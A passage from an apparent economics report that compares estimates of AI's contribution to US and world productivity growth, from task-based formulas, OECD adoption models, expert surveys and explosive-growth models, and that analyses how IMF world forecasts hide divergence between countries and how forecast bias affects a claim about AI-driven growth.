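| Use the boost instead of the saving | 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 | 19.9% |

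Dropping the profitability factor has the largest effect, multiplying the estimate by 4.3. Switching from a saving to a boost multiplies it by another 2.75. Merali's new evidence about AI, including the assumed progress, multiplies it by only 2.4. Acemoglu's formula gives a gain of 1.7% if the experiment is accepted in full.

Merali's 20% boost could still be the better estimate if firms and households buy much more of what AI makes cheap. Hulten's shortcut ignores this response, which matters when savings are as large as 64%. With the same inputs, a standard production function gives a gain of about 8% if the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, and about 12% if the share of spending on each task stays constant. It gives exactly Merali's 20% if every 1% fall in the relative price of AI-assisted work leads people to buy 2% more of it relative to other work. That last assumption might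 hold for some products, such as software, but it seems generous for the whole economy.

The experiment may also overstate or understate AI's effect. AI raised earnings by $0.83 a minute on analysis and writing, but on tasks that needed several steps with outside tools it raised them by only $0.18, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But participants had only a chat window with limited tools, so the experiment probably understates what more recent AI agents can do. If the 8% yearly improvement lasted ten years, the boost would be over 300% by the end, so the midpoint understates the final level of productivity.

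### How many firms will use it

OECD staff use a version of the same multiplication that replaces profitability with adoption. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, calculate the gain for each industry as

productivity gain = gain per task × share of tasks exposed × share of firms adopting

For the gain per task they use 30%, the average of the three most precisely estimated effects from experiments. They don't multiply by labour's share, 0.57, because they reason that someone who finishes a task sooner also uses a computer and an office for less time, so the saving applies to capital as well. That choice alone raises the result by about three quarters.

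Exposure, the share of tasks that AI can speed up, depends on the industry. It is 50 to 80% in finance, information technology, publishing and professional services, and about 10 to 30% in farming, mining and construction. The low end of each range is for the language models of 2023 on their own, and the high end is for those models with extra software built on top of them.

Filippucci and colleagues count a firm as adopting AI only if it uses AI regularly in its core business, so occasionally drafting an email with it doesn't qualify. They then project adoption to 2034 along the S-shaped paths of earlier technologies: electricity for the slow case, computers and the internet for the medium case, and mobile phones for the fast case. For the United States, the projections range from 30% to about 60% of firms.

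For an industry like banking, the gain over ten years is roughly 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 4.5% in the slow case and 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 14.4% in the fast case. For construction, the same calculation gives 0.9% and 5.4%. Countries with more banks and software firms therefore gain more than countries with more factories. These estimates are rough because some firms already use AI and have already made part of their gains.

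Filippucci and colleagues estimate that AI would add 0.4 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth across the whole US economy in the slow case and 1.3 in the fast one. They compare this with computers and the internet, which added about 1 to 1.5 points a year in the mid-1990s. Even the slow case would be large by recent standards, since labour productivity in the G7 grew by an average of 0.6% a year in 2014–23, according to a 2026 OECD report cited in Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026).

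The staff estimates have risen since 2024, when *Miracle or Myth* put the gain in US total factor productivity at 0.6 percentage points a year at most. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) modelled 65 US industries and put the gain at up to 0.9 points. Both papers give the researchers' own views. The OECD's December 2026 outlook puts the gain in labour productivity at 0.6 points at most, less than half the labour productivity gain in the 2026 paper's fast case.

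The fast case assumes both quicker adoption and more capable AI, so its 1.3 points don't show how much each contributes. Because the estimate multiplies adoption by the other factors, the gain would be half as large if adoption were half as high as assumed, however good the models were.

### Counting the failures

Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* starts with 40% of labour income exposed to AI, about twice Acemoglu's share. Like Acemoglu's estimate, it counts only the exposed work that is feasible and profitable to automate. It projects that AI will raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. Doubling the exposure roughly doubled Acemoglu's estimate, but counting only that work kept the result small.

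The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude estimate how long tasks in real conversations with users would have taken a person without AI, and how much time Claude had saved. In *Estimating productivity gains*, Anthropic used these estimates to calculate that current models could add 1.8 percentage points to annual US labour productivity growth over a decade, about the same as Merali's figure. Anthropic noted that the estimated savings may be too high, because the conversations don't show how long people spent on a task afterwards, for example checking the answer.

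The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that the company later halved the estimate after counting how often Claude failed. On requests that businesses sent through software, Claude succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than an hour, and about 45% of the time on tasks of more than five hours. Claude failed most often on the longer tasks, which offered the largest savings, and an average saving calculated only from successful tasks doesn't reflect those failures. Success rates were higher in conversations, where people could correct Claude, and stayed above 50% for tasks of up to about 19 hours.

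The estimates below are converted to yearly rates. The OECD staff and Anthropic figures are for labour productivity, so they are somewhat higher than figures for total factor productivity would be.

| Estimate | How much exposed work AI does | Points added to US growth each year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 23% | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, to 2035 | Limited to feasible and profitable uses | about 0.15 |
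| Filippucci and colleagues, slow case | About 30% of firms adopt | 0.4 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, fast case | About 60% of firms adopt | 1.3 |
| Anthropic, first estimate | Broad adoption, failures not counted | 1.8 |
| Merali, 2025 | All of it | 1.8 |

The estimates rise roughly in proportion to the share of exposed work that AI is assumed to do. Experiments on individual workers can measure how much time AI saves, but they can't show how many firms will use it in 2035.

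### What the multiplication leaves out

The formula measures savings against an earlier cost, so it counts nothing when AI helps to design a drug that nobody could have made before. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu presented the estimate as covering AI's whole effect on the economy while leaving out its most important channels. This is a fair criticism of the claim, and it applies equally to the larger estimates that use the same method.

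AI-led research is probably the most important omission. Making accountants faster raises productivity once, but making scientists and engineers faster produces new ideas sooner, and those ideas can keep raising productivity in other industries for as long as research stays faster. Aghion and Bunel used a task-based method to estimate gains of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, but they thought the gains would fade unless AI also automated the production of ideas.

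Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) tried to include this channel by treating AI partly as a new method of innovation. They found that software products and software research contributed half of the 2% average yearly growth in US nonfarm business labour productivity between 2017 and 2024, and half of the 1.2-point increase from the 2012–17 rate. One point a year is a large contribution, but software includes far more than AI, and most of those years came before ChatGPT.

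The formula can also make AI's effect look too large, because it leaves out bottlenecks. When one activity becomes much cheaper, people often spend a smaller share of their money on it, so further improvements add less to overall growth. Economists call this drag on growth the Baumol effect. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US spending on AI computing grew more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output, adjusted for quality, grew more than 2,000% a year. At those rates, the price of a given amount of AI output falls by nearly 90% a year. An industry whose prices fall that quickly can increase its output very quickly for years without becoming most of GDP. Filippucci, Gal and Schief expect the Baumol effect to have only a small impact on AI's gains over the next decade.

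People can be the bottleneck too. When Merali had language models do the analysis and writing tasks alone, the strongest scored more than 6 out of 7, while unassisted people averaged about 3.5. People working with AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had, because they improved the weak models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse. A firm could remove this bottleneck by letting the model work alone, but then someone would have to accept unchecked work.

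Economists can check these estimates only loosely against national productivity data. Imas at first concluded in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains in experiments were not yet showing up in national figures, but changed that view in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the US data.

### Asking the experts

Researchers who use a survey don't have to choose a formula, since respondents can weigh whatever they think matters. Karger and colleagues, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities, ran their 2026 survey from October 2025 to February 2026. They used answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey and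 had to explain their forecasts in writing.

Each respondent first forecast US growth given everything they believed about the future. They then repeated the forecast under three assumptions about what AI could do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenarios describe what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as a person, and respondents had to judge how much of that ability firms would use.

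The median forecasts for average yearly growth were:

| Group | 2025–29, overall (%) | 2025–29, rapid AI (%) | 2045–49, overall (%) | 2045–49, rapid AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

The overall medians are above the official and private baselines of about 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run, though the two long-run forecasts that the paper compares for 2045–49 are 1.3% and 1.6%. But US growth averaged about 2.4% in 2021–25, so a respondent who expected recent growth to continue would have given nearly the same answer. The screen where respondents entered their forecasts also prominently displayed past growth, and Karger and colleagues suggest that this may have pulled answers towards past rates.

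Economists' median growth forecast for 2025–29 was 2.0% with slow AI progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. On average, they gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. Weighting the three growth rates by those probabilities gives 2.5%, the same as their overall forecast. The official baseline of 2.0% matches their median forecast for slow AI progress.

Under rapid AI progress, the economists' typical 80% range for growth in 2045–49 was 1% to 7%. Karger and colleagues calculate that even 3.5% growth would leave the US economy about 25% larger in 2050 than 2.5% growth would.

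The sample calls for some caution because 147 of the 4,866 invited experts, about 3%, finished the survey. Only two economists in the final sample came from the group of well-known names that included Nobel laureates. The economists who answered were also younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues reweighted the results for experience and location, which changed them little, but reweighting cannot correct for the views of people who declined to answer.

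### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

Experts might differ on growth because they disagree about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI would do to an economy. The researcher Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that the disagreement was mainly about AI's future capabilities. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of published estimates in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They say AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence, able to do almost any intellectual task a person can, while economists mostly don't.

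Karger and colleagues found the opposite among the economists they surveyed. About 84% of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 reflected individual economists' uncertainty about the future. About 16% came from economists expecting different growth within the same scenario, and only 0.3% came from their giving the rapid scenario different probabilities. On this measure, almost all of the disagreement was about AI's economic effects.

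For example, if one economist gives rapid progress a 10% chance and another gives it 30%, and both expect it to raise growth by one point, their forecasts differ by only 0.2 points. If they agree on the odds but one expects 2% growth in ordinary conditions and the other 3%, their forecasts differ by about one point. So disagreement about AI's capabilities can't change forecasts much among people who think even very capable AI would add only about a point to growth. For someone who expects rapid progress to bring 30% growth, the same difference in odds would change the forecast by more than five points. Cunningham could therefore still be right about the gap between these economists and people who expect explosive growth.

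The split also combined the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement about how likely each one was counted as disagreement about economics. The middle half of economists gave slow progress a probability of 17% to 60%. But economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart, and the spread in probabilities would explain only about a tenth of the disagreement attributed to economics. Karger and colleagues add that respondents may have imagined different kinds of AI under the same scenario, though the respondents' written reasons suggest that most imagined something similar.

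Economists and AI experts forecast different growth rates even when told to assume the same rapid progress in AI. Economists expected 3.5% and AI experts 5.3%.

The economists gave Karger and colleagues several reasons for expecting modest growth. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, power plants and data centres take years to build, and an ageing population and trade wars could offset some of the gains. Some said that no developed economy had ever sustained double-digit growth. Respondents with the highest forecasts mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

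### The argument for growth of 30% a year

No group in the survey had a median anywhere near 30%, a rate at which an economy doubles in less than three years. The figure comes from the literature on explosive growth, and Karger and colleagues cite a 2021 report by Tom Davidson for it. The argument starts from a standard model of production:

output = technology × capital^0.4 × labour^0.6

Doubling the capital in this model, with technology and the number of workers unchanged, raises output by only 32%, because each worker can use only so many machines. Investment adds machines but not workers, so each further addition of capital raises output by less, and long-run growth depends on how quickly technology improves and the workforce grows.

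If AI and robots could do everything that workers do, investment would buy labour as well as machines. The model then becomes

output = technology × capital

Doubling capital now doubles output, and growth no longer slows as capital accumulates. The growth rate is the share of output invested times output per unit of capital, minus the share of capital that wears out each year. With rough figures for a rich economy, that is 0.25 × 0.33 − 0.05, or about 3.3% a year.

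Full automation alone therefore doesn't make growth explosive. For 30% growth with the same investment, each dollar of capital would have to produce about $1.40 of output a year, more than four times as much as now. Cheap AI workers might achieve this directly, but in the models the increase usually comes through research. If AI also does the research, a larger economy can run more AI researchers. They improve technology, which makes the economy grow faster and pays for still more AI researchers.

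Suppose that every doubling of capital in this economy also raises technology by 41%:

| Capital, relative to the start | Years since the start | Output growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 10 |
| 4 | 22 | 18 |
| 8 | 27 | 28 |
| 16 | 30 | 43 |

Growth starts at 5%, above the earlier 3.3%, because technology is now improving too. It passes 30% after about 28 years, and each doubling takes much less time than the one before. Output becomes infinite in year 37. Something outside the model would have to stop the process before then, and the dispute is about whether that would happen at 5% growth or at 50%.

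### Objections to the argument

The result depends heavily on how much research improves technology, and new ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If every doubling of capital raised technology by 7% instead of 41%, growth would take about 150 years to reach 30%. Both numbers are guesses, because nobody has measured how much AI researchers would add at that scale.

Bottlenecks are perhaps the strongest objection to projections of sustained growth of 30% a year. Suppose the economy needs all of its tasks in fixed proportions, and AI does 90% of them for free while people do the rest. Every worker can move to the remaining 10%, so output can rise at most tenfold. Spread over 20 years, that adds about 12% a year, and over 50 years, less than 5%. If people had to do half of the tasks, output could only double. Growth of 30% a year could last only if AI and robots did almost everything,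 including the tasks that firms find hardest to automate.

Defenders can answer that the share of tasks left to humans would keep shrinking as AI improved, so the ceiling would rise. This is plausible for work that is merely difficult, but less so where customers want a person or the law requires one, as it might for judges or nurses.

The survey is weaker evidence against explosive growth than it first appears, because its rapid scenario describes AI that surpasses people at most tasks, while the growth models predict explosive growth only if AI can do nearly all of them. But Erdil and Besiroglu, who set out the case for explosive growth in 2024, gave it only about a 50% chance by 2100 even if AI could broadly replace human labour. Their reasons for doubt included regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of making AI do what people intend.

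The lack of precedent is a weaker objection. World growth was far below 1% a year before the Industrial Revolution, and an economist in 1700 could have said that no country had ever sustained 3%. But that acceleration took generations, and the economists who cited power plants and data centres were partly making a point about speed. Growth of 30% a year would require factories, electricity supply and mines to expand at roughly the same rate, unless the economy shifted towards goods that need few of them.

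## How a steady world total hides divergence between countries

World growth is an average, so a forecast of it can be exactly right while every country forecast behind it is wrong. Suppose one bloc produces 60% of the world's output and grows 1 point faster than forecast, while the other produces 40% and grows 1.5 points slower. The error for the world is

0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × (−1.5) = 0

The world forecast looks perfect, although the typical miss was more than a point. For any number of countries with weights w and errors e, the squared errors split into two parts:

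weighted average of e² = (world error)² + spread of the countries' errors around the world error

In the example, the left-hand side is 0.6 × 1.0² + 0.4 × 1.5² = 1.5. All of it comes from the spread between countries, so scoring only the world forecast would miss it entirely.

Some of this cancelling is systematic. When oil prices rise, exporters outside the war zone gain part of what importers lose. When an American company buys Korean chips for a data centre, the purchase adds to Korea's GDP but not to America's. An economist could forecast US data centre spending correctly and still get Korea's growth badly wrong.

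### How much each country counts

The IMF weights countries by GDP at purchasing power parity. If a haircut costs $2 in one country and $20 in the United States, 100 haircuts in the first country are worth $200 at market exchange rates but $2,000 at American prices. Purchasing power parity values them closer to $2,000, so it gives poorer countries, where services are cheap, a larger share of world output than market exchange rates do.

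In April, the IMF (2026) forecast world growth for 2026 of 3.1% at purchasing power parity and 2.6% at market exchange rates. The second figure weights each country by a three-year moving average of its GDP in dollars. The IMF's forecasts for country groups imply that emerging and developing economies make up roughly 60% of world output on the first measure and 40% on the second.

If the 60% bloc in the example were the emerging economies, market exchange rates would swap the weights:

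0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × (−1.5) = −0.5

The perfect world forecast is now half a point too high, although no country's error has changed.

Even at purchasing power parity, small poor countries have almost no influence on world growth, because the weights depend on total output. If fifty countries each made up 0.05% of the world economy and each grew 4 points less than forecast, world growth would be only 0.1 points lower. The IMF's greater optimism about low-income countries therefore hardly affects the accuracy of its world growth forecasts.

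### The same 3.1%, six months apart

In both April and October, the IMF forecast world growth of 3.1% for 2026. Between those dates, it raised its forecast for advanced economies by 0.3 points and cut its forecast for emerging and developing economies by 0.2 points. With the weights above, the two changes almost exactly cancel.

| IMF forecast of growth in 2026 (%) | April | July | October | Change, April to October |
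|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Advanced economies | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.1 | +0.3 |
| Emerging and developing economies | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.7 | −0.2 |
| South Korea | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 | +1.4 |
| United Kingdom | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | +0.5 |
| India | 6.5 | 6.4 | 7.0 | +0.5 |
| United States | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.1 | 1.7 | −3.3 | −6.4 |

The October figures come from *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (Fortune, Xinhua and 后, 2026). At market exchange rates, which give advanced economies more weight, the same changes would have raised the world forecast by about 0.1 percentage points.

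AI explains only some of these upgrades. The IMF reportedly attributed Korea's upgrade to foreign demand for semiconductors, but India's to resilient demand at home and strong services.

### The first-quarter surprise

The IMF's July update shows how uneven the AI boom has been. In the first quarter of 2026, annualised growth in the four largest net exporters of AI hardware (Taiwan, South Korea, Thailand and Malaysia) beat the IMF's April forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points. Korea grew 7.5%, against a forecast of 1.8%. The rest of the world's countries fell short by an average of 0.3 points. Yet world growth was 3.0%, above the forecast of 2.7%.

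These figures can't all be averages with the same weights. The four exporters produce only about 4% of world output at purchasing power parity, so the world's error should have been about

0.04 × 4.4 + 0.96 × (−0.3) = −0.1

For world growth to beat the forecast by 0.3 points, the four would have to make up about 13% of the world economy.

The IMF does not say how it weighted the two averages. The −0.3 is most likely a simple average, in which Malta counts as much as China. The typical country could then have fallen short of its forecast while some very large ones beat theirs. China grew at an annualised 8.1%, faster than the IMF had forecast, helped by public infrastructure spending and high-tech manufacturing. It makes up about a fifth of world output at purchasing power parity, so each point of growth above its forecast adds about 0.2 points to world growth. Germany grew at 1.4%, twice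 the forecast rate.

On this reading, the four exporters account for a little under 0.2 points of the world's 0.3-point surprise. That is a lot for 4% of the world economy, but a reader who saw only the two averages might think AI hardware explained the whole surprise.

The comparison probably also leaves out many of the poorest countries. The IMF's quarterly figures cover about 90% of world output but only about 80% of output in emerging and developing economies, so almost all the missing output is in those economies.

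A surprise in one quarter also affects growth for the whole year. Korea's annualised surprise of 5.7 points means that by the end of March its GDP was about 1.4% higher than forecast. If it had then grown at the pace the IMF expected in April, growth for 2026 would have been about 1.4 points higher than forecast. The IMF raised its forecast by only 0.7 points in July and by another 0.7 in October. This looks like slow revision, but in July IMF staff had reasons to expect some of the gain to fade, since Korea relies heavily on energy from the Middle East.

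### What it means that 32 economies produce 95% of growth

According to Xinhua, the IMF said in October that 32 economies accounted for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April. It had cut its forecasts for about 47% of economies.

A country's contribution to world growth is its share of world output times its growth rate, so growth is normally concentrated in the large economies. The 30 economies that the IMF lists individually in its July update produce about 83% of world output. If every country grew at the same rate, those 30 would account for about 83% of growth.

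The fall from 54 to 32 is more informative, but the war may explain a good part of it. Suppose growing economies add 3.3 points to world growth and shrinking ones subtract 0.2, leaving 3.1. An economist who counts countries from the largest contributor down reaches 95% of 3.1 after about 2.9 points, or 89% of what the growing economies add. Without the shrinking economies, the count would have to reach 95% of the 3.3 points. Dozens of small economies produce the last few per cent, so the list can get much shorter even if no growing economy has changed.

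If the IMF measures concentration against the net total, a collapse in Gulf output makes growth elsewhere look more concentrated. In October the IMF forecast that the economies of Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar would each shrink by at least 10% this year.

The 47% share of downgrades also sounds worse than it is, because a share below half means the median economy's forecast stayed the same or rose. The share gives a 0.1-point cut the same weight as Saudi Arabia's 5-point cut since July.

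### Separating AI from the war

The April edition gives the clearest estimate of the war's effect, because IMF staff had nearly finished their forecasts when the war began and published their world forecasts from before and after it. Without the war, they would have forecast world growth of 3.4% in 2026 instead of 3.1%. They estimated that the war lowered growth by 0.2 percentage points in advanced economies and 0.3 in emerging and developing ones.

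Whether a country imports or exports energy affected the revision to its forecast more than its income did. Compared with January, staff cut their forecasts of cumulative growth for 2026–27 by 0.5 points for low-income energy importers and by 0.2 points for advanced economies that import energy. Their forecasts for energy exporters stayed the same or rose, except in the conflict region.

There is no matching forecast without the AI boom, so an estimate of its effect has to come from comparing countries. If energy importers that sell AI hardware did better than energy importers that don't, AI is a likely reason. These are the IMF's revisions between April and July, adding the changes for 2026 and 2027:

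| Country | Revision (points) | A top-four AI hardware exporter? |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | +1.1 | Yes |
| Thailand | +0.5 | Yes |
| Malaysia | 0.0 | Yes |
| Türkiye | −0.4 | No |
| Philippines | −0.5 | No |
| Mexico | −0.7 | No |

The exporters did better, but the 1.6-point gap between Korea and the Philippines is not a clean measure of AI's effect. Thailand's government also passed emergency spending measures, and the forecasts for the other countries changed for local reasons. Selling AI hardware evidently doesn't guarantee an upgrade either. Lawder lists Mexico among the suppliers whose forecasts the IMF raised in October, but in July the IMF had cut Mexico's forecast and said that uncertainty would keep holding back its economy.

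The IMF's October estimates suggest that the AI boom has changed world growth less than headlines imply. IMF staff estimated that closing the Strait of Hormuz would have cut world growth by 0.9 points this year, but that rerouted oil, extra production elsewhere, falling inventories and lower oil use reduced the loss to about 0.3 points. Without those adjustments, growth would have been 2.5% instead of 3.1%, according to ThaiPublica's report on the IMF's October press conference (2026).

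Adding the 0.3 points back to 3.1% gives 3.4%, the IMF staff's forecast before the war. So the other surprises since February, including AI, seem to have added roughly nothing on balance, though rounding could easily hide 0.1 points either way. AI can still be supporting growth, because the pre-war forecast already included a strong boom. But the adjustments in energy markets, worth 0.6 points, have probably done more than any new strength in AI to keep the world forecast at 3.1%.

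The hardware exporters' gains also depend heavily on demand from two countries. Fortune reports that the United States and China account for more than three quarters of net import demand for chips and other AI equipment. If companies there cut their orders, the IMF's forecasts for Korea, Taiwan, Thailand and Malaysia would all be too high.

### Who gains from using AI?

Selling chips and using AI are different ways to gain, and the countries that benefit from one may not benefit from the other. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF staff paper, modelled the gains from use. They started from three things that differ between countries:

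- exposure, or how much of a country's work is in industries that AI can affect
- preparedness, or how ready the country is to adopt AI
- access to the data and technology that AI requires

They linked these to the productivity growth each country could expect from AI, then fed the results into a multi-industry model of the world economy in which prices and trade adjust over time. They concluded that AI would widen income gaps between countries and could boost growth in advanced economies more than twice as much as in low-income ones. Better preparedness and access would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

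A much simpler calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a country's gain is proportional to exposure × preparedness × access:

| | Exposure | Preparedness | Access | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country | 0.50 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| Poor country today | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| Poor country with the rich country's preparedness and access | 0.35 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

The rich country at first gains 2.2 times as much as the poor one, and it still gains 1.4 times as much after the poor country has caught up on everything a government can change quickly. The remaining gap comes from differences in the work people do. A language model can speed up fewer tasks in a country where most people farm, and moving people into other work takes decades.

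In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan (2026) measured exposure to AI by combining scores for each occupation with employment data from 141 countries. High-income countries were substantially more exposed than low-income ones, and Europe and Central Asia were 50% more exposed than sub-Saharan Africa. The measure also predicted how much people in each country use AI, based on figures from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. That makes it more credible as a guide to adoption, but high exposure can mean lost jobs as well as higher productivity.

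Murugan also found that a country can be exposed to AI through the wages its migrants send home. Tajikistan's own exposure is below average, but counting money sent from Russia puts it above average, because that money equals 37% of Tajikistan's GDP and Russia is very exposed. This may overstate the effect if the calculation uses Russia's average exposure and most Tajik migrants work in construction or other manual jobs, since AI may threaten their wages much less than those of Russian office workers.

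The finding that rich countries could gain more than twice as much as poor ones rests on less evidence than its frequent repetition suggests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes it to one study, probably the IMF staff paper, so the two are probably not separate estimates. In RIETI's *Perspectives from Around the World 223*, a column summarising their work, Cerutti and colleagues say the size of AI's effect on productivity remains highly debated. The ratio between rich and poor countries' gains may be more reliable than the size of either gain, because an error in how much AI saves per task would affect both.

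Even when the gap between countries is modest, applying a world estimate to a single country can mislead. Suppose AI adds 0.6 percentage points a year to growth in advanced economies, 0.4 in most emerging ones and 0.25 in low-income countries, and that low-income countries make up 7% of world output. AI would then add about 0.5 points to world growth. A finance ministry in a low-income country that added 0.5 points to its own forecast would overstate the gain by a factor of two.

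Cerutti and colleagues also expect AI to have an unusual effect on exchange rates. When a country gets richer, productivity usually rises fastest in goods it can export, such as cars. Wages rise across the economy, so haircuts and restaurant meals become more expensive compared with those abroad. Economists call this the Balassa-Samuelson effect. AI may instead raise productivity most in services that people buy locally, which would make those services cheaper compared with those abroad. If so, AI would also slowly change the price comparisons that purchasing power parity is based on.

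### The case that AI could help poorer countries catch up

Poorer countries might gain more from AI than their exposure to it suggests, because expertise is scarcer there. An AI system that helps with diagnosis saves a doctor in a rich country some time, but in a district without a doctor, it could let a nurse provide care that nobody provided before. The task-based formula would miss most of that second gain. The falling price of computing should also help poorer countries.

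Krishna Srinivasan, who heads the IMF's Asia and Pacific department, said in a September interview with Yicai that AI could add 0.2 to 0.8 points a year to growth in emerging economies. The range is almost the same as the IMF's 0.1 to 0.8 points for the whole world, so it does not imply that emerging economies would gain on rich ones. It also doesn't contradict the IMF staff model, because "emerging economies" include China and Malaysia, which are far better placed to use AI than most low-income countries.

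The nurse would need electricity, an internet connection and some training. In July the IMF said that low-income countries would have to close gaps in electricity supply, digital infrastructure and skills to gain from AI. Preparedness is meant to measure such gaps, so the argument that these countries will catch up depends partly on their governments closing them. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the new output from scarce expertise would appear in GDP, and some of it, like better care at a free clinic, might barely appear.

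Countries that fall behind on AI would not necessarily fall behind overall. The IMF's July forecast puts 2026 growth at 4.8% in low-income countries and 1.7% in advanced economies. The difference per person is smaller because populations grow faster in low-income countries, but a gap of a few tenths of a percentage point in growth from AI would more often slow their catching up than reverse it.

### What forecasters could publish

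The IMF publishes more than the 3.1% that most people see. Its October edition also has a table at market exchange rates, one for output per person, and a figure that compares its forecasts with outturns. A few more numbers would make divergence much easier to see, as an invented world of five economies shows:

| Economy | Weight | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | +0.6 |
| B | 30% | −0.4 |
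| C | 10% | −0.6 |
| D | 6% | −1.0 |
| E | 4% | −1.5 |

The world error is zero, but the median error is −0.6 points, and four of the five forecasts were too high. The output-weighted average error for the two smallest economies is about −1.2 points. A reader could see from any of the last three figures that the forecast had gone wrong in most places, and each takes one line to report.

The same figures would be useful for revisions. Forecasters could publish the share of economies with upgrades alongside the share with downgrades, and the median size of each. They should also state whether each average is simple or weighted, which would have cleared up the puzzle in the July update. When they report how concentrated growth is, they could say whether they subtract the declines of shrinking economies from the total.

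Separate forecasts for named shocks would help most with AI. The IMF could publish each country's forecast with and without the AI boom, as it did in April for the war. Nobody could check the forecast without the boom against actual growth, but the difference between the two would show how much growth the IMF attributed to AI in each country. Researchers could later compare that with estimates of what AI contributed.

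Forecasters also need to choose the groups before the results come in. The IMF sensibly used customs codes to pick its four AI hardware exporters, but it compared their growth with the April forecasts after the boom had shown up in the data. After almost any boom, someone can find a group of countries that beat their forecasts by several points. If the IMF kept the same group in every edition, including those published after the boom fades, its average forecast error for that group over several years would be much better evidence of whether forecasters underestimate AI.

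## Applying the track record to a claim about AI growth

Suppose someone claims at the end of 2026 that AI will raise US growth to 2.5% in 2030, against a baseline of 2.0%. The 2.5% matches the median forecast in Karger and colleagues' survey of economists, and the 2.0% matches the typical official forecast for the medium run. To decide how far to trust the claim, a reader has to establish what it means, compare it with similar past forecasts, correct for their bias, attach a range and say what would count against it.

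### What the claim means

The survey supports a weaker claim than this. Its "2030" figure is an average for the five years 2025–29, which is easier to forecast than a single year because good and bad years partly cancel out. The 2.5% also covers everything that affects growth, including AI. The same economists expected output per hour to grow 2.0% a year, close to the recent rate of 1.94%. Much of the half-point gap therefore seems to come from economists expecting growth to continue at its recent rate while official forecasters expected it to slow.

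The baseline also changes. According to the St. Louis Fed, the median projection of Federal Reserve policymakers for growth in 2028 rose from 2.1% to 2.2% in June. Measured against 2.2%, the claimed gain would shrink to 0.3 percentage points even if no one's view of AI had changed.

A version of the claim that someone could score is that the IMF will report in October 2031 that US GDP grew 2.5% in 2030, and that growth would have been 2.0% without AI. Readers can check only the first part, because nobody can observe what growth would have been without AI.

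### Correct both numbers or neither

A reference class is a set of past forecasts similar enough to a new one to indicate its likely error. The obvious choice is the IMF's forecasts for three to five years ahead, which Celasun and colleagues found were about half a point too high for the median country in 2004–17. Subtracting half a point from 2.5% leaves 2.0%, which seems to eliminate the gain from AI.

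That calculation is misleading because the 2.0% baseline is itself an official medium-run forecast, so the IMF's record applies to it at least as well as to the claim. Correcting both gives 1.5% without AI and 2.0% with it, which leaves the half-point gap unchanged. The record is therefore a reason to expect lower growth in 2030 from sources other than AI, but not a smaller contribution from AI.

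US forecasts also may not need the full correction. The IMF was less optimistic about bigger economies, though only among emerging and low-income countries, and a single country's bias is hard to measure. With a typical miss of 1.8 points and 14 years of data, the average error is uncertain by about 1.8/√14, or 0.5 points. Unbiased forecasts for a country would still show an average error of half a point or more, in either direction, about three times in ten. With so little evidence, it would be reasonable to correct by half the measured bias, which would put growth at 1.75% without AI and 2.25% with it.

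Five-year forecasts for the United States alone would be a closer match than the IMF's forecasts for the whole world. But CBO's record starts in 1976, so it contains at most nine non-overlapping five-year periods, several of which straddle the same recessions.

### The range around the claim

For a single year, the bias matters much less than the size of the typical miss. If the typical miss is 1.8 points, the average squared error is 3.24, and a half-point bias contributes only 0.25 to that. Removing the bias would cut the typical miss to about 1.73 points.

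The fully corrected claim is 2.0% growth, and a typical miss of 1.8 percentage points in either direction gives a range of 0.2% to 3.8%. If errors follow a bell curve, growth has a 39% chance of reaching 2.5% when the central forecast is 2.0%, and a 50% chance when AI adds half a point to that forecast.

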